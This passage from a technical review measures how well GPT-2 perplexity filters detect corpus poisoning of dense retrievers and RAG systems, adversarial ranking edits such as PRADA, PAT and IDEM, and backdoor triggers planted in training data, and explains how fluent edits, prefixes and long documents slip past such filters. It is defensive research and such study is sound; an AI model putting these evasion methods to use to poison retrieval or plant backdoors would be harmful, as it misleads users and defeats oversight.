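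### What AUC leaves out

None of this affects the AUC, which doesn't depend on how many poisoned passages a corpus contains. The AUC also gives little weight to the thresholds a defender could use, because false positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the curve's width. A filter that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, and everything from there on, would have an AUC of 0.99. On the Natural Questions corpus, it would flag 26,800 clean passages before the first poisoned one.

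A GPT-2 perplexity filter missed every *PoisonedRAG* passage despite an AUC of 0.773. When Kumar and Sahaym set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate, it still missed 81% of them. With poison built from the same template, the calibrated threshold missed all the poisoned passages in a financial corpus, 55% in a legal one and 6% in a medical one.

An evaluation should report the true and false positive rates at the threshold the defender would use, and explain how the defender chose it. Of the 21 published evaluations Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 report no false positive rate at that threshold. Comparisons between filters are fair only at the same false positive rate, since any filter can catch all the poison by flagging nearly everything.

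Readers also need to know how many clean passages were used to measure the false positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym measured a rate of zero on the medical corpus, but they tested at most 400 passages, so the true rate could be 0.75% or more. A rate of 0.75% would produce 20,000 false flags in a corpus the size of Natural Questions. Readers also need the rate for each source and an estimate of how many flags would be correct in a corpus of realistic size.

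### Whose text the filter removes

Using GPT-2 as the scoring model most obviously disadvantages people who write in languages other than English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, describes GPT-2 as heavily English-centric, with weaker and less stable probabilities in other languages. Its detector did worse on multilingual text with GPT-2 than with GPT-Neo, which was trained on more varied data. Calibration sets also contain fewer passages in smaller languages, so a high error rate on those passages barely changes the overall error rate.

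Spelling has a large effect on the perplexity of short texts. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for the same sentence with "goodd". One typo in a long article would hardly change the score, so false positives are mainly a risk for people who write short posts with nonstandard spelling. Dialect writing is probably at risk too, since a model can assign low probability to dialect spellings that were rare in its training data. This is an inference, since Alon and Kamfonas found false positives among misspelled prompts but did not score dialect separately.

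Misspellings raise the perplexity of English learners' writing, but a limited vocabulary lowers it. *gpt detectors are biased against non native english writers*, a forum discussion, quotes research suggesting that low perplexity from limited vocabulary may be one reason detectors mistake non-native writing for machine output. A learner who spells correctly may pass a filter that removes high-perplexity text more easily than a native speaker with a less predictable style. If the filter also removed unusually predictable text, it could remove that learner's writing.

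The false positives on code and mathematics suggest that technical sources lose text too. *The Pile* offers some evidence of the effect on trained models. It compares two models of the same size, one trained on raw English web text and the other on CC-100, a web dataset filtered to remove pages with unusually high or low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. The model trained on CC-100 did better on WikiText, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, but worse on *The Pile*'s own sample of Wikipedia. It was much worse on GitHub code, at 1.65 bits per byte against 0.93, and on scientific papers, at 1.82 against 1.26. *The Pile* hypothesizes that the perplexity filter caused the gap, but the two datasets may differ in other ways.

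A defender can limit the damage by setting flagged passages aside instead of deleting them, and having someone who knows the language or subject review them. Reviewing 26,800 passages is impractical, though, so the threshold would have to be much stricter than the 99th percentile.

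## Testing on passages made by swapping tokens

Likelihood filtering owes its good reputation largely to one experiment. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2 could be used to separate ten token-swapped passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. Other tests on similar text mostly had similar results, although an earlier test that measured error rates found that the filter also removed a few percent of the clean text.

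### How the attack works

Zhong and colleagues attacked dense retrievers, which compare lists of numbers instead of matching words. A neural network called the query encoder turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a passage encoder does the same for each passage. The retriever scores a passage by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, then returns the passages with the highest scores. An attacker with a copy of the encoders can therefore work out how well any string of tokens would rank before posting it.

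The attack adapts HotFlip, a 2018 method for fooling text classifiers. It starts from a random passage in the corpus and keeps the length fixed at 50 tokens. At each step it picks a random position and searches for the token that would most increase the passage's average similarity to a set of training questions. Testing every token in the vocabulary would be slow, so the attack first uses the gradient to estimate how much each replacement would change the similarity. It then measures the actual effect of the most promising candidates and keeps the best one. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues grouped similar training questions and built one passage per group.

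They counted the attack as successful on a test question if at least one adversarial passage appeared in the top 20 results. The attacker had not seen any of the test questions. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on the search dataset MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
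| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The 98.1% is for Contriever, the most vulnerable of the five retrievers, which was trained on raw text without labelled pairs of questions and passages. The others needed more poisoned passages, but with 500 the attack succeeded against every retriever on at least half of the questions. Success means only that a poisoned passage appeared in the results, since the experiment did not include a model that writes answers.

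The passages worked on new subjects but not on new retrievers. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the financial questions in FiQA. When Zhong and colleagues tried passages made for one retriever on another, the success rate was below 0.5% between similar models and zero between different families. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, also found that the attack does poorly without access to the retriever and is weaker against more recent retrievers. But they cut the time to make a passage from four hours to 15 minutes, so an attacker with access can now make many more.

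### Why the passages are improbable

The passage Zhong and colleagues built for a group of basketball questions includes the words "bracelet rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk". A few suit the topic, since Russell was a famous player and the Bulls are a famous team. The others have no obvious connection to basketball, and hardly any word follows from the one before. The passage also contains the non-word "draftity", probably because the attack swaps pieces of words and can join pieces that don't belong together.

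The attack produces text like this because its target score depends only on similarity to the questions and doesn't penalize replacements that break a sentence. It makes 5,000 replacement attempts on 50 positions, an average of about 100 per position, so little of the original passage is likely to survive. The starting text also has little effect on the success rate. When Zhong and colleagues started from a row of blank placeholder tokens, the success rate with ten passages fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%.

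A search that ignores grammar is extremely unlikely to end on a grammatical passage. With about 30,000 tokens to choose from at each of 50 positions, there are about 10²²⁴ possible passages. If English allowed 30 sensible choices at each position, about 10⁷⁴ of these would read as English, or one in 10¹⁵⁰.

Retrievers' similarity scores barely depend on word order, so maximising similarity does little to make the attack's text readable. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that rearranging the tokens of a sentence, even reversing it completely, hardly changed its similarity to the original. Which words the sentence contained mattered much more. Deleting "animal" or "fastest" from "Which animal is the fastest?" lowered the similarity sharply, while deleting "is" or "the" had little effect. An attack that maximises similarity therefore gains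 little from using any of its 50 tokens on words like "is" and "the". These are among the easiest words for a language model to predict, so leaving them out raises the perplexity further.

Token-swapped passages are still somewhat more predictable than random tokens, whose perplexity under GPT-2 is typically 50,000 or more. The passages contain groups of related words and repeat some words. One published example includes "bonuses" four times. Token-swapped passages should therefore score between English and random tokens, but much closer to random tokens.

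### The GPT-2 test

In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the mean log-likelihood of ten adversarial passages and of Wikipedia passages from the same corpus. They had made the adversarial passages for Contriever and Natural Questions. They plotted both groups in a histogram and concluded that GPT-2 separates them "almost perfectly". They proposed this score and a cap on the size of passage embeddings as two simple defences.

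The result is believable, given how the attack chooses its tokens, but ten passages are too few to establish a detection rate. Even if a threshold caught all ten, the true rate could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). All ten also came from the same procedure and targeted the same retriever.

The histogram is even less informative about false positives. Zhong and colleagues give no threshold, no true or false positive rate and no AUC. If one in a thousand clean passages had an extreme score, those passages would be almost invisible in such a plot, but there would be about 2,700 of them in the whole corpus. The clean text also came only from Wikipedia, which is easier to predict than forum posts or multilingual text.

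The adversarial passages were less than half as long as the average Natural Questions passage. This may have exaggerated the gap slightly, but it can't explain a near-perfect separation.

An attacker could also make the passages shorter. Against the fine-tuned Contriever, 50 passages of 20 tokens each succeeded on 81.6% of questions, about the same as 50-token passages (80.9%). Even 10-token passages succeeded on 63.5%. Gibberish that short would probably still stand out from typical prose, but less clearly from captions, headings and other short clean text.

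Zhong and colleagues also tried passages that opened with a fixed sentence of misinformation, followed by optimised tokens. Ten of these succeeded on 59.6% of questions. The GPT-2 test did not cover them, although they are closer to what a real attacker would want because a reader can understand the message. They should have lower perplexity than pure gibberish, since part of each passage is ordinary English.

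Zhong and colleagues warn that an attacker might overcome the filter by "incorporating natural language priors into the attack". The attack would then score each replacement on how probable it keeps the text under a language model, as well as on how much it raises the text's similarity to the questions.

### The cost in clean text

Three years earlier, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, had measured the error rates that the later test lacks. They built short texts that a model would wrongly judge similar to a given input in four tasks: recognising paraphrases, searching documents, suggesting chat replies and summarising articles. Two of their methods, a version of HotFlip and a stronger one they called aggressive, ignored grammar.

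They scored these texts and real text with GPT-2, set the threshold so that it removed 90% of the adversarial texts, and measured how much real text it removed as well:

| Real text | False positive rate, HotFlip | False positive rate, aggressive method |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft paraphrase pairs | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Quora questions | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Newspaper articles (document search) | 4.6% | 0.8% |
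| Chat dialogues | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles (summaries) | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Song and colleagues describe this as little to no false positives, which is fair for a small collection. But in a collection as large as Natural Questions, even the lowest HotFlip rate, 1.5%, would discard about 40,000 clean passages to remove 90% of the adversarial ones. The rates may be higher than the Wikipedia histogram suggests because much of the real text was single questions and chat messages, whose scores vary more than those of full passages.

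Accepting a lower detection rate didn't always reduce false positives much. With a threshold that removed only 80% of the HotFlip texts, the false positive rate fell from 4.6% to 1.2% on the document-search articles, but only from 3.2% to 3.1% on the CNN and Daily Mail text. About 3% of the CNN and Daily Mail text apparently had a higher perplexity than most of the HotFlip texts, so any reasonable threshold would have flagged it.

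Song and colleagues had also already tried the approach the appendix warns about, making likelihood under a language model part of the target. Removing 90% of these adversarial texts also removed between 13.7% and 94.9% of the real text, depending on the method and the task. Each of their texts had to match only one input, whereas a passage that must rank highly for many questions leaves less room for fluent wording. Even so, the near-perfect separation in the GPT-2 test depended on an attacker who had not tried to avoid detection.

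### Later tests on Quora and other collections

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, compared several attacks on SimLM, a more recent dense retriever. They took the top search result for up to 100 questions from each of six datasets and, for each result, built a nonsensical document with a similar embedding. They measured perplexity with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. In their histograms for Quora, the perplexities of the HotFlip documents are clearly separated from those of the genuine ones.

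They also give average perplexities for each attack, and four sets appear below. The random-token method replaces 30% of a genuine document's tokens with random ones. The embedding method, which Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues devised, alters the document's embeddings and uses a second model to turn them back into text.

| Dataset | HotFlip | Random tokens (30%) | Embedding method |
|---|---|---|---|
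| FiQA (finance) | 6,072 | 1,664 | 159 |
| Natural Questions | 8,022 | 2,889 | 231 |
| Touché-2020 (arguments) | 14,038 | 7,366 | 522 |
| Quora (forum questions) | 59,469 | 10,266 | 462 |

The histograms cap perplexity at 5,000, far below the HotFlip average for Quora. That average is so high partly because Quora questions are only about 11 words long, which makes extreme scores more likely.

The random-token results show that a little damage is enough to raise perplexity. If clean tokens have an average log-likelihood of −3.3 and random ones −11, replacing 30% of the tokens would bring the average to −5.6, a perplexity of about 270. The measured average perplexities are at least six times as high. Outliers probably account for some of the difference, but a random token also makes the words after it harder to predict.

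The embedding method is an important exception because its documents are nonsense too. A language model judged that 94% of those made for Natural Questions, and 99% of those made for Quora, did not answer the question. Yet according to Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, a perplexity filter struggles to tell the Quora documents from genuine ones because their perplexities overlap so much. They attribute this to the model that turns embeddings back into text, which predicts each token from information about the whole document and so tends to choose tokens that fit together. A perplexity filter catches text whose tokens don't fit their neighbours, so it can miss text that is useless to a reader but whose tokens do fit together.

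Perplexity depends on the choice of tokens even among attacks that ignore grammar. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 to score 50 passages from each of several attacks and found the highest perplexities for HotFlip. Their own attack, which also replaces tokens but favours words that are important in the corpus, scored lower. They suggest that HotFlip introduces more unusual tokens.

### The gradient-made text in *MIRAGE*

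Chen and colleagues found a similarly wide gap on biomedical text in *MIRAGE*, with a median log-perplexity of about 1 for clean documents and close to 5 for gradient-made ones. The fluent documents from their own attack score about the same as clean ones. The gradient-made documents came from GCG, which also produced the optimised chatbot prompts that Alon and Kamfonas tested. Most of those prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, even though part of each was an ordinary request. This suggests that *MIRAGE* uses base-10 logarithms, because a natural log-perplexity of 5 would mean a perplexity of only 148.

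Chen and colleagues used GCG to find tokens that would make a language model give a chosen answer, which doesn't help a document rank in the search system. None of the GCG documents reached the top five results on the biomedical questions. An adaptation of Zhong and colleagues' attack reached the top five for 66.0% of questions when each document targeted a single fact, but the median of 5 doesn't apply to those documents. The comparison is therefore good evidence that gibberish generated using gradients has high perplexity, but weaker evidence that the filter stops attacks that would otherwise succeed.

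### Gibberish attached to readable text

Wang and colleagues point out that attackers often use optimised tokens as a prefix to a longer, fluent text that contains the misinformation. The prefix gets the document retrieved, and the fluent text lowers the document's average perplexity.

Suppose the prefix has 50 tokens with a mean log-likelihood of −9, and the fluent text after it averages −3.3 per token. The prefix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. With 250 fluent tokens after it, the whole document averages −4.25, which is a perplexity of about 70. With 500 fluent tokens, the perplexity falls to about 46, and many clean documents score higher than that.

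In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) tested attacks that add tokens chosen using gradients to genuine but irrelevant documents, either in one place or spread throughout the text. They used documents from Natural Questions and FiQA and four retrievers, including Contriever and ANCE, and found that GPT-2 perplexity was effective at detecting these attacks. It failed when the added text was readable, such as when the attacker inserted the user's question into the document.

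## Testing on genuine documents with small edits

To make a page rank higher, an attacker can replace a few words in a genuine document or add a sentence to it. Perplexity filters do much worse on these documents than on token-swapped passages, because the score is averaged over the whole text and most of the text is unchanged. On one benchmark of about 10,000 edited passages, a GPT-2 filter was right 74.5% of the time for one kind of edit and 50.8% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

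### How averaging hides an edit

Suppose an edit affects k of a passage's n tokens, and each of the k tokens loses D nats of log-probability (nats are the units that natural logarithms give). The other tokens keep their scores. Then

fall in mean log-likelihood ≈ kD / n

and the perplexity rises by a factor of exp(kD/n). The formula is approximate because an odd word also makes the next few words harder to predict, and because a rare replacement may split into more tokens than the original word did.

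Here is a constructed example, which compares a fully scrambled passage with a longer one that contains three odd words of one token each.

| | Scrambled passage | Edited passage |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage (n) | 50 | 200 |
| Changed tokens (k) | 50 | 3 |
| Loss per changed token (D) | 7 | 7 |
| Fall in mean log-likelihood | 7 | 0.105 |
| Perplexity before | 30 | 30 |
| Perplexity after | about 32,900 | 33.3 |

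Clean passages differ from one another by far more than 3.3 points of perplexity. If their log-perplexities have a standard deviation of 0.4 (the invented figure used earlier for a single source), the AUC for the edited passages is about 0.57, and a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 2% of them.

Changing a fixed number of tokens, such as three, is harder to detect in a longer passage because the effect on the score is diluted. Changing a fixed share of the words lowers the score by the same amount at any length, but the drop is easier to detect in a longer passage, whose score is less noisy. Scoring tokens or chunks separately is one way to counter dilution, but the tests below all use a single score for the whole text.

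### Three attacks on one benchmark

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, built a benchmark from MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million short passages with search queries. The attacks target a neural ranking model, which reorders the candidates that a simpler keyword search has found. For each query and attack, Chen and colleagues picked a passage that the model had ranked between 51st and 1,000th, edited it, and kept the edited version if it moved up. The test set contains 10,065 edited passages, each paired with its original. They come from three attacks:

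- PRADA finds the words that matter most to the ranking and replaces them with near-synonyms.
- PAT puts a short phrase at the start of the passage. It searches for tokens that raise the ranking, but also uses a language model to keep the phrase fairly fluent and on topic.
- IDEM has a text-generating model called BART write sentences that link the query to the passage, then inserts the one that best combines ranking effect and coherence.

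Chen and colleagues set the perplexity threshold at 44.0, which gave the highest accuracy on a separate training set of original and edited passages. Using edited passages to set the threshold gave the filter an advantage over one calibrated on clean text alone.

| Attack | Edited passages flagged | Originals flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 76.4% | 27.3% | 74.5% |
| PAT | 45.4% | 26.0% | 59.7% |
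| IDEM | 27.6% | 26.1% | 50.8% |

The filter flagged IDEM's passages barely more often than the originals. A different threshold would not have helped. When Chen and colleagues tuned the threshold for IDEM alone, they got 24.3, which flagged 58% of the originals and was only 52.1% accurate.

The filter also flagged more than a quarter of the originals, although almost the same threshold had flagged only 4.5% of clean documents in the web-page test described earlier.

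### Why word substitution is the easiest to detect

PRADA changes many words and chooses replacements that often don't fit the sentence, so both k and D are large. *EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compares the effects of each attack on a passage about prenatal vitamins. PRADA raises the passage's GPT-2 perplexity from 19.2 to 100.5. The edited passage contains the phrases "you are took" and "vitamins and metallurgical" (originally "minerals"). PRADA picks replacements whose embeddings are close to the original word's, but words with close embeddings can differ in grammatical form.

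PRADA replaced six words in this passage of roughly 55 tokens. Solving the formula for the loss per replacement gives about 15 nats, including the reduced likelihood of neighbouring words. That is twice the loss in the constructed example, and the passage is much shorter, so the edits are easy to see in the score.

PAT raises the perplexity of the same passage only to 33.8. It adds "no, if anyone could even take preca" at the start and changes nothing else. For added text, D is the gap between the average log-likelihood of the new tokens and that of the original passage, and n includes the new tokens. Here D is about 4 nats. The phrase begins like English and breaks off mid-word, as one would expect from a search that balances fluency against ranking. *Order-Disorder* (2022), which introduced PAT, had already concluded that a simple perplexity threshold could not stop it effectively, because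 a loose threshold misses more of the attacks.

If an added sentence is as predictable as the text around it, D is zero, and the average stays the same however long the sentence is. IDEM comes close to this. Its version of the vitamin passage opens with a complete sentence saying that children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins. The sentence makes little sense, but the passage's perplexity falls slightly, to 18.4, probably because the phrase "prenatal vitamins" now appears twice.

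The position of the sentence probably helps. According to *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023), which introduced IDEM, the attack placed fewer than 30% of its sentences in the middle of the document and usually placed them at the start, where they give the scoring model context for everything that follows. The attack also worked well with other text generators in place of BART, including a fine-tuned GPT-2.

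### What the filter does to search results

Accuracy on equal numbers of clean and edited passages is a poor measure of whether a filter improves a search engine, so Chen and colleagues also measured ranking quality. They used MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank in the top ten, which averages a score over all queries. A query scores 1 if its first relevant document ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if no relevant document is in the top ten. Measures like this ignore lower positions because, as Liu and colleagues note, users pay most attention to the top results.

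Each query had up to 1,000 candidate passages, of which at most three were edited. The filter removed suspicious candidates before the neural model ranked the rest.

| | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.392 |
| Attack, no filter | 0.360 |
| Attack, perplexity threshold of 44.0 | 0.273 |
| Attack, perplexity threshold of 472 | 0.360 |

The filter did more than twice as much damage as the attack. It discarded about 26% of the genuine candidates, including an average of 0.31 relevant documents per query. A query that loses its only relevant document scores zero. If 30% of queries lost theirs, that alone would lower MRR@10 from 0.360 to about 0.25.

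The filter recovered a little of this loss by removing documents ranked above the relevant one. It removed about 2.5 such documents per query, but only 0.13 of them were poisoned. Even a perfect filter could have raised MRR@10 by only 0.032, the amount the attack had lowered it.

Chen and colleagues then found the perplexity threshold that gave the best ranking quality on a separate set of queries. This threshold, 472, was so high that the filter removed almost nothing. It caught 1.18% of the edited passages and left MRR@10 at its value under attack. Its accuracy was 99.6%, but a filter that flagged nothing would have done about as well, since nearly all the candidates were unedited.

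### Grammar checks, spam scores and trained classifiers

Chen and colleagues ran the same tests on other detectors. The table shows accuracy on each of the three attacks, with settings chosen using all three, and MRR@10 after filtering. Without a filter, MRR@10 under attack was 0.360.

| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% | 0.273 |
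| Spam score | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 0.122 |
| Grammar acceptability | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% | 0.304 |
| BERT classifier, passage only | 93.1% | 97.6% | 94.2% | 0.379 |
| RoBERTa classifier, passage only | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa classifier, passage and query | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.345 |

The grammar detector is a language model trained on sentences that people had labelled as acceptable or unacceptable English. Neither it nor the perplexity filter was trained on adversarial documents. Both flagged about 26% of the originals, but the grammar detector caught 72.4% of the edited passages and the perplexity filter caught 49.3%. The difference was largest for PAT, probably because the grammar detector doesn't average over tokens, so one broken phrase can count against an otherwise normal passage. IDEM's complete sentences contained far fewer grammatical errors for it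 to detect. The grammar detector also discarded so many relevant documents that it didn't improve the search results.

The spam score measures suspicious concentrations of search terms, and the order of the attacks from easiest to hardest to detect was the reverse of the order for perplexity. IDEM was the easiest because its sentences tend to repeat words from the query. Relevant documents also contain those words, so the spam filter discarded an average of 0.74 relevant documents per query, which explains its very low MRR@10.

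Only the classifiers given the passage without the query improved the search results. With a stricter cut-off than the one in the table, the BERT classifier reached an MRR@10 of 0.386, recovering about four-fifths of the loss caused by the attack. Giving RoBERTa the query as well made it more accurate on individual passages but lowered MRR@10 to 0.345, worse than with no filter. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had partly learned to recognise relevance. The edited passages were made to look relevant, so a classifier given the query can learn to treat relevance as a sign of poison and discard the documents that users want.

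The trained classifiers missed most passages from attacks they had not seen. A RoBERTa classifier trained only on PRADA caught 99.8% of PRADA's passages, 0.4% of PAT's and none of IDEM's. One trained only on IDEM caught 96.1% of IDEM's passages, 11.7% of PAT's and 2.2% of PRADA's. With a threshold tuned only on PRADA, the perplexity filter still caught 31.5% of PAT's passages, but it also flagged 16% of the originals. The grammar detector was the most reliable on unfamiliar edits. When Chen and colleagues tuned it on PRADA or PAT alone, its accuracy over all three attacks was still about 73%, compared with less than 70% for the classifiers.

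### Word substitutions that fool text classifiers

Attackers also swap words to make a classifier give the wrong answer, such as labelling a negative film review as positive. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 perplexity on several of these attacks. The results below are for two of them against a BERT classifier. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, while BAE replaces them with words that BERT predicts from the context.

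| Text (median length) | Attack | AUC, perplexity | Caught at a 10% false positive rate | AUC, density detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (44 words) | TextFooler | 0.910 | 76% | 0.969 |
| News (44 words) | BAE | 0.730 | 31% | 0.969 |
| Long film reviews (161 words) | TextFooler | 0.769 | 49% | 0.977 |
| Long film reviews (161 words) | BAE | 0.673 | 27% | 0.969 |
| Short film reviews (16 words) | TextFooler | 0.731 | 32% | 0.877 |
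| Short film reviews (16 words) | BAE | 0.670 | 22% | 0.810 |

Yoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity does better than chance but not well enough to serve as a detector. BAE was harder to detect than TextFooler on all three kinds of text, which would follow from the formula if words chosen to fit the context lose less log-probability. Perplexity worked better on news than on long reviews, where a few changed words affect the average less, but it also did poorly on the shortest texts, whose scores are noisy.

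The perplexity filter also detected attacks better when more words were changed. In a test on the long reviews, Yoo and colleagues let the attacker keep changing words after fooling the classifier. The filter's AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.790 against TextFooler, and from 0.784 to 0.844 when the target was a RoBERTa classifier.

Yoo and colleagues' density detector, in the last column, examines the internal features that the attacked classifier computes for each text, not how natural the text is. It flags texts whose features are unlike those of the training data. It needs access to the classifier and its training data, but no examples of attacks. A simpler detector that looks for rare words usually beat perplexity, though not on news edited by TextFooler, where its AUC was 0.842.

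### Newer edits and higher rankings

Attacks on search have become both more effective and harder to detect with perplexity. Bigdeli and colleagues compared several attacks on MS MARCO passages originally ranked between 51st and 100th. Their own attack, EMPRA, generates text that is close in meaning to both the query and the top-ranked result.

| Attack | Edit | Mean GPT-2 perplexity | Moved into the top ten |
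|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.3 | |
| PRADA | Replaces up to 20 tokens | 94.4 | 3.5% |
| Brittle-BERT | Adds up to 12 tokens, often gibberish | 107.9 | 81.3% |
| PAT | Adds up to 12 tokens | 50.9 | 30.6% |
| Query pasted at the start | Adds the query | 45.4 | 86.9% |
| IDEM | Adds a sentence of up to 12 tokens | 36.4 | 87.4% |
| EMPRA | Adds generated text | 34.4 | 95.6% |

PRADA's edits, which the perplexity filter detected best in the 2023 benchmark, are the least useful to an attacker here. A detection rate averaged over several attacks can therefore overstate the protection a filter gives. Brittle-BERT is the exception because its gibberish is both effective and easy to see, but an attacker has little reason to use it when pasting in the query works at least as well.

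Perplexity varies as much among genuine passages as these attacks change it. In the same study, unedited passages from the very bottom of the rankings had a mean perplexity of 50.5, almost the same as that of the PAT-edited passages from higher up.

Human reviewers may not do much better. Bigdeli and colleagues asked two annotators whether passages looked manipulated. On average, the annotators judged 50% of the originals to be free of manipulation, compared with 63% of IDEM's passages and 42% of PRADA's. Sending flagged passages to a reviewer is therefore a weak safeguard against this kind of edit, at least if the reviewer sees only the text.

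*Led to Mislead* (2026) repeated the perplexity measurements on MS MARCO and found the same order. Original passages averaged 45.1, compared with 118.4 for PRADA, 54.7 for PAT and 43.7 for IDEM. Passages from the study's own attack, in which a fine-tuned large language model writes the added sentence, averaged 42.5 or 44.8, depending on the model. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (2024), which has a language model edit the document in several steps, likewise reports that the perplexities of original and edited documents overlap so much that a threshold would either discard too many originals or miss many edited documents.

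*Led to Mislead* and *EMPRA* both used GPT-2 for scoring. A newer model might increase D by giving misplaced words an even lower probability relative to suitable ones, but it would not change the share of tokens the attacker edited.

*One Word is Enough* (2026) reports that changing a single word in a document can change its ranking, with success rates of up to 91%, mostly for documents in the middle of the rankings. Even if the new word added 15 nats to the total negative log-likelihood, as PRADA's did in the vitamin passage, it would raise the perplexity of a 200-token document only from 30 to about 32.

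A perplexity filter can also miss gibberish in a long document. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added ten optimised tokens to genuine documents to make them harder to find. In one example, a biology article of roughly 2,000 tokens ends with a string of programming terms. If each added token had a negative log-likelihood of 7 nats, the article's perplexity would rise by less than 4%. Across four corpora of about 50,000 to 62,000 documents each, only 2.7% to 11.4% of the edited documents scored above the 100th-highest perplexity in the original corpus, a threshold that would flag about 0.2% of clean documents.

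Yet every edited document had a higher perplexity than its own original. A wiki that keeps old versions of its pages could measure how much each edit raises perplexity, so that differences between documents wouldn't affect the result. But honest edits can also raise perplexity, and a sentence like IDEM's, which lowered the perplexity of the vitamin passage, would still go undetected.

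## Testing on training data with hidden triggers

A trigger in training data can be a single word, which barely changes the perplexity of a whole document. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for such words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far the perplexity falls. It finds most odd words inserted into short texts, but does badly against inserted sentences and grammatical patterns used as triggers. Poison in the web text that language models train on ranges from gibberish, which a perplexity filter should catch, to ordinary prose, which it would probably miss.

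### How a trigger gets into a model

To plant a backdoor in a classifier, an attacker adds training examples that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label. For example, if the model sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the attacker might insert the meaningless word "cf" into some negative reviews and label them positive. Nothing else in these reviews explains the positive label, so the model learns that "cf" means positive. It still classifies ordinary reviews correctly, but the attacker can make it label a negative review positive by adding "cf". Researchers usually measure such a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test texts containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

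Rare strings make good triggers because genuine text almost never contains them, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the false association and no user activates the backdoor by accident. Their very low probability under the scoring model can expose them, but averaging hides it in a long text. A trigger with a negative log-likelihood of 12 nats raises the perplexity of a 200-token passage only from 30 to 31.3.

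### Deleting one word at a time

ONION is mainly a way to clean the texts that users send to a model that may already have a backdoor. It has four steps:

1. Compute the GPT-2 perplexity of the full sentence, p₀.
2. Delete the first word, compute the perplexity p₁ of what remains, and put the word back. Do the same for every other word.
3. Give each word a suspicion score, fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ.
4. Delete every word whose score is above a threshold and pass the rest of the sentence to the model.

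Qi and colleagues set the threshold as low as they could without hurting the model's accuracy on clean validation text.

In an invented example, a sentence has ten one-token words, each with a negative log-likelihood of 4 nats, so its perplexity is exp(4), or 55. Inserting a one-token trigger with a negative log-likelihood of 12 nats raises the average to (40 + 12) / 11 = 4.73, a perplexity of 113. Deleting the trigger brings the perplexity back to 55, so the trigger's suspicion score is 58. Deleting an ordinary word raises the perplexity to about 122, because the trigger then makes up a larger share of the sentence, so the ordinary word's score is about −9.

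Real sentences are messier. In one film review, ONION deleted the trigger "mn" but also the harmless word "screen".

Qi and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, tweets and news, with one, three and five trigger words per text respectively, or a single trigger sentence. These are the attack success rates against a BERT classifier, without and with ONION:

| Trigger | Film reviews | Tweets | News |
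|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% → 38% | 100% → 53% | 100% → 52% |
| Medium-frequency words | 100% → 33% | 100% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| Common words | 93% → 39% | 99% → 23% | 100% → 13% |
| A whole sentence | 100% → 76% | 100% → 59% | 100% → 37% |

Across all models and attacks, ONION lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. Even a common word can stand out, since putting it in the wrong place makes the sentence read unnaturally.

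The rare-word attack on film reviews still succeeded 38% of the time for two reasons. ONION deleted the trigger from only 690 of 912 poisoned reviews, and the attack succeeded on all the others. The model also chose the attacker's label for 18% of the reviews where ONION had deleted the trigger, partly because it sometimes misclassifies reviews anyway (its error rate on clean reviews was about 9%).

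ONION also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, most of them rare. This does little harm because a classifier can usually do without a word or two. But ONION deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews, compared with 78% of the poisoned ones, so discarding whole texts at the same threshold would do far more harm. The small loss of clean accuracy in *ONION* therefore doesn't show that a filter that discards documents would have a low false positive rate. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) uses the method in roughly this way, scoring each whole text by how much deleting a word changes its perplexity.

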